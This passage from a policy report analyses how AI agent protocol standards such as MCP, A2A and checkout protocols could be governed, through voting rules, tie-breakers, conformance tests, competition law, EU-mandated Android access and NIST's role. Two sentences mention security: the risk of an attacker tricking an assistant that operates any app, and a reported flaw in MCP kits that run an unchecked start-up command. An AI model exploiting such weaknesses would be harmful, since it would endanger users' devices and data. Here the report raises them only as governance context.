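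A power to remove leaders would constrain the veto more directly. PyTorch, an AI software project that also has a permanent lead, lets a large majority of its core maintainers remove that person. At the IETF, 20 eligible participants can start a recall, and a committee of randomly chosen participants decides it by a three-quarters majority. A lead who helped their employer by blocking a sound proposal would risk losing the role. But MCP's two leads would have to propose such a rule themselves. Open procedures also don't make influence equal. Bucknall and colleagues cite a finding that the most influential tenth of the IETF's contributors wrote 32% to 42% of its drafts between 2010 and 2019.

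Publishing budgets and membership decisions would be cheaper and easier to adopt. It wouldn't reduce anyone's private benefit, but it would help outsiders see who pays for what and whom the foundation turns away. Some members might object that they negotiate less freely in public. Publication would have more effect if users could act on what they learned. Gamba and colleagues found that earlier tools kept serving their users' interests for longer where people had a formal way to challenge decisions, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission's rulemaking process for automated investment advisers.

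### A neutral tie-breaker

Two sponsors who hold out against each other would settle on a standard sooner if a third party could pick the winner. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, this third party doesn't know which proposal is better and decides only how long to wait before choosing one at random. Waiting eliminates the weakest proposals, but eventually another month of delay does more harm than the gain in quality is worth.

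With quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, their condition implies that the referee should step in once every sponsor with a quality below 1/(1 + 2*v*) would have conceded. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that gives these results:

| The winner gets | Best time for the coin toss | Expected quality with that toss | With no referee | With a toss on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the loser's share | 17 months | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
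| Double | 14 months | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Triple | 10 months | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

A referee adds little when the sponsors have little at stake. As *v* rises, the benefit grows and the best deadline comes earlier.

Few committees would openly choose a standard at random. Farrell and Simcoe warn that firms might refuse to build a standard that won by chance, and that the rule would attract weak proposals because any entry could win. A sponsor with a strong proposal would also prefer a longer contest, so a committee would have to adopt the rule before anyone submitted a draft. In practice, the referee could be a government agency that sets a deadline, a group of members with no stake in the result, or a large customer. For example, a retailer that takes orders through both checkout protocols could announce that it will drop one of them next year.

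### Settling a point early

Private benefits are usually smallest before anyone has built a product, so early rules should meet less resistance. Among the agent protocols, discovery looks like the best candidate for an early rule because ARD is still a draft. If its sponsors agreed now that any search service must label results that a hotel has paid for, they would lose little money today, though the rule could cost them a lot once they sold paid results.

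A committee can also settle part of a standard and leave the rest open. One committee on modem standards ended a deadlock by deciding "to put both protocols into the standard", and Farrell and Simcoe think a partial standard like this makes converters cheaper and better. But they add that vendors will accept an incomplete standard too readily if customers buy the converters while vendors and customers share the cost of delay. A shop would be in the customers' position if it had to support two checkout protocols because their sponsors had agreed on only half the fields.

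### Conformance tests

A sponsor that has accepted a common standard can still gain an advantage by departing from it. Tests expose these departures, which reduces the private benefit of secret extensions and makes the standard more valuable to everyone else. Simcoe describes "plug fests", where competing vendors connect their products to see what breaks, and certification schemes, which let products that pass carry a logo. He thinks tests may be enough on their own where network effects are strong, since a product that can't connect will lose customers anyway.

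A2A would benefit from an official test to show which Agent Cards don't work. APIs.io may have failed some cards because it used outdated rules.

People also have to use the tests. Bucknall and colleagues credit the spread of encrypted web connections to free tools, browser warnings about unencrypted sites, and a US government requirement that its own websites use encryption. They suggest similar steps for MCP servers, such as free automatic scans and a warning in the official software kits when an agent connects to an uncertified server.

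Warnings like these would give the certifier considerable power, as Cloudflare already has over the agents it lists. Certification can also support fees. The group behind HDMI, the video connector, charges manufacturers 15 cents a unit but only 5 cents if they display its logo. Small developers would therefore have reason to object unless testing was free. A test can also check only what the standard covers, so a host could pass every MCP test and still put its own flight search first.

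### Paying a rival to agree

Cash would be the simplest way to settle a contest between two sponsors, but competition law discourages such payments. This lowers *γ*, the share of what one side gives up in a concession that benefits the other side.

Competition law allows ordinary standards work. Under the EU's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standards agreement will normally be lawful if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to adopt the standard, and everyone can get access to it on fair terms. Buying votes is riskier. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that these tactics were not immune from competition law.

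There are good reasons for the limits. Suppose two companies that own hosts agreed on a checkout standard and one paid the other for its support. The payment might be a fair price for compatibility, or the recipient's share of the gains from a plan to keep charging shops 4%. Farrell and Simcoe say it can be hard to tell technical necessity from self-interest. American mobile carriers, for example, helped write a standard for codes that tell a handset which networks it may use. They could lock the codes to stop customers from taking a phone to another carrier.

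A public promise can partly replace a payment. Two standards bodies, VITA and the IEEE, have encouraged patent owners to state, before members vote, the most they will charge. Farrell and Simcoe compare this to a side payment that goes to every adopter. If the sponsor of a checkout protocol also owned a host, it could likewise promise to cap its fees. A cap of 1% instead of 4% would let shops keep $3 more on a $100 sale. Each sponsor would have to make its promise independently, because competitors that agree on prices risk breaking the same law.

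### Laws that require access

Changing a committee's rules won't help if a leading firm would rather have no common standard. The "Reluctant Leader" in the earlier example earned 12 without a standard and 11 if its own design became the standard. If a law added an expected penalty of 2 for refusing, the firm's disagreement payoff *B* would fall from 12 to 10, and it would prefer a standard based on its own design.

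The penalty also has to come soon enough to matter. In March 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to disclose how Windows computers communicate with office servers, so that competitors' servers could work with them. Microsoft appealed and lost in 2007. Meanwhile, the Commission fined it another €280.5 million for supplying incomplete technical documents, and later €899 million for charging too much for them, which a court reduced to €860 million. In October 2007 Microsoft cut the price of the documents to a single payment of €10,000. The developers of Samba, a free alternative to Microsoft's server software, got them that December, and in December 2012 they released a version that could fully replace one important type of Windows server. The order worked in the end, but Microsoft had more than eight years to strengthen its position.

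UK Open Banking went better, probably because the regulator set up an organisation to write the standard. In 2017 the Competition and Markets Authority ordered the nine largest banks to let other firms read a customer's account data and start payments, with the customer's consent and through a common interface. The banks had to pay for the organisation that designed it. Several banks missed the January 2018 deadline, and the required work wasn't finished until 2024. By then, more than 10 million people and small businesses were using the service. That shows demand for the interface, but not that banks compete harder for customers. The neutral organisation's trustee resigned in 2021 after an independent investigation found serious weaknesses in how the organisation was run.

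The EU's Digital Markets Act places duties on the largest platforms in advance, so the Commission doesn't have to prove harm each time. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) supports applying it to AI assistants. Most people carry only one phone, so an assistant needs access to that phone to serve them, and ordinary competition cases can take a decade to produce a remedy.

On 16 July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to open eleven features of Android to rival assistants. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, about 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices, and many of the most useful features have been almost exclusive to Google's assistant, Gemini. Under the order, our traveller could call a rival assistant with a spoken phrase, let it see her screen, and have it operate the hotel's app in the background. Google can't charge for this access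 and has to offer rivals each new function as soon as its own services get it. Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of the changes, and another year to let users call several assistants by voice.

A second order requires Google to start sharing anonymised search data with rival search engines in January 2027, and AI chatbots with a search function are also eligible to receive it (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). Neither procedure can lead to a fine, but a separate finding that Google broke the Act could cost it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The Android order therefore lowers Google's *B* and shortens the head start that is part of its *D*.

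Google argues that giving outside apps such deep access bypasses the phone's safety protections (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). It has appealed both orders to the EU's General Court (Telecompaper, *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*), news that Euronews dates to 29 September (*Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). An appeal doesn't by itself suspend the deadlines.

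The security argument has some merit, because an attacker who tricked an assistant that can operate any app could do great damage. The Commission partly accepted it by letting Google limit five features, including control of other apps, to assistants that meet privacy and security conditions. Google must publish its final conditions by 1 May 2027, and each review can take no more than four weeks.

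Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) identifies this as the main weakness of the order. The five features are the ones a rival needs most, and Google approves the outside certifiers and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also suspend an assistant on consistent evidence of harmful practices, but the order sets no clear test for how strong that evidence must be. In an earlier decision on Apple, the Commission refused to let a platform owner choose who benefits from access. The order also requires Google to publish fewer progress reports than the April draft did, and it often describes a result where the draft required a specific software interface. Both changes will make it harder for rival developers to check whether Google is complying.

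The order would help other companies with assistants more than it would help the hotel. It gives OpenAI better access to Android phones, but it gives a flight database no right to appear in ChatGPT. The order may even reduce the hotel's control. An app's owner chooses which tasks to offer through the app's official functions, but when an assistant operates the app through the screen, the Commission mentions only the user's consent. This could bring disputes like the one between Amazon and Perplexity to phones.

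Marro and Torr call mandates of this kind "reactive and narrow". That description fits the Microsoft case well. The Android order is also narrow because it covers one company's system, but the Commission issued it less than six months after opening the proceedings.

### When the referee is a government

The US government has its own stake in agent standards. In February 2026 its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to promote trusted adoption and, in a passage quoted by Bucknall and colleagues, to cement "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". The second aim follows national policy. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, describes a January 2025 executive order that commits the government to sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI.

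The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry, has also started developing standards for agents. The ITU, whose members include governments, published requirements and evaluation methods for agents in March 2025. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, on subjects such as risk management and human oversight. These standards would affect how a company builds and supervises an agent more than how the agent exchanges messages with other agents.

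A referee with a stake in the outcome can still break a deadlock. If the referee in the two-firm game picks the American firm's design 90% of the time, with *C* at 10, *B* at 6 and *D* at 6, the American firm expects 15.4 and the foreign firm 10.6. The process is unfair, since a fair coin would give each firm 13, but the foreign firm still does better than the 6 it would get without an agreement. If a larger home market raised that 6 to 11, the foreign firm would leave and build its own standard. China's market may well be that large, so a contest with an openly American referee could end in two sets of protocols.

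NIST has a mixed record in choosing standards. In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a new encryption standard, and it let them attack one another's designs in public. In 2000 it chose a design by two Belgians, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard. In 2006 it recommended a random number generator that the US National Security Agency had promoted. Researchers showed in 2007 that whoever chose the generator's constants could have built in a secret way to predict its output, but NIST didn't drop it until 2014. NIST presumably chooses more fairly when outsiders can test the candidates. Outsiders can test a signature format, but it is much harder for them to test a rule about who should bear the loss when an agent makes a mistake.

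The goal of national dominance gives NIST no obvious reason to favour Google over Stripe. American companies sponsor most of the agent protocols, so NIST could be fairly neutral between them. It might be less neutral between the large AI companies and the tool makers or shops that depend on them, if the government measures dominance by how well the AI companies do.

### The case for leaving things alone

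Every option above depends on someone knowing enough to write a good rule, and early wireless standards give reason to doubt that anyone will. In Updegrove's account, which Farrell and Simcoe quote, HomeRF disappeared, Bluetooth found a use at short range, and Wi-Fi won at longer range. A committee that had chosen one of the three at the start would probably have served some users badly.

In a more recent example, MCP's maintainers added an optional way to control access to servers in March 2025, which relied on a method for agents to register automatically. Many server developers lacked the expertise to set it up safely. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study that found flaws in the registration method on 96.6% of the servers it tested. The maintainers moved to another method that November but kept the old one as a fallback so existing software would still work. If a law had required the first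 method, replacing it would have taken longer.

Doing nothing also has a downside, because *D* and the difficulty of changing a design both grow as people build on it. In April 2026 the security firm OX Security reported that MCP's official kits pass a start-up command to the computer without checking it, so an attacker who can change the settings can run any program. One proposed fix would have stopped every existing server launched this way from starting until its developer published a new file. Anthropic replied that the host's developer was responsible for protecting the settings. Whoever was right, the fix would have been much less disruptive a year earlier.

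Rival protocols are most useful when they serve different needs and translation between them is easy. A bank that admits only suppliers it has vetted and a traveller looking for a quiet hotel could reasonably use different discovery services. Two checkout protocols that carry the same order to the same shop are harder to justify. The shop has to pay to support both, and their sponsors have more at stake in the outcome each year.

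### Where each option would do most

| Option | What it changes | Layer where it would do most | Who would object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royalty-free patents | Lowers *v* by narrowing the gap between winner and loser | Payment, where established firms own many patents | Patent owners |
| Balanced voting and removable leaders | Who can block a decision | Tool use, where hosts and tool makers want different things | Founding members and current leads |
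| Published budgets and membership decisions | What outsiders can find out | Tool use and agent-to-agent messages, which share a foundation | Members that prefer to negotiate in private |
| Neutral tie-breaker or deadline | How long a contest lasts | Payment, between rival checkout protocols | The sponsor with the stronger proposal |
| Early rules | *v*, before it grows | Discovery | Firms that hope to sell places in search results |
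| Conformance tests | *D* from private extensions | Agent-to-agent messages | Vendors with their own extensions, and small developers if tests cost money |
| Public caps on fees | The cost of making a concession | Payment | Hosts that charge shops |
| Mandated access | The leading firm's *B* | Identity, where platforms decide which agents to admit | Platform owners |
| A government as referee | Who decides | Identity, if outsiders can test the candidates | Foreign sponsors |
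| No new rule | Nothing at first, though *D* may grow | Message formats, where translation is cheap | Firms that have to support several formats |
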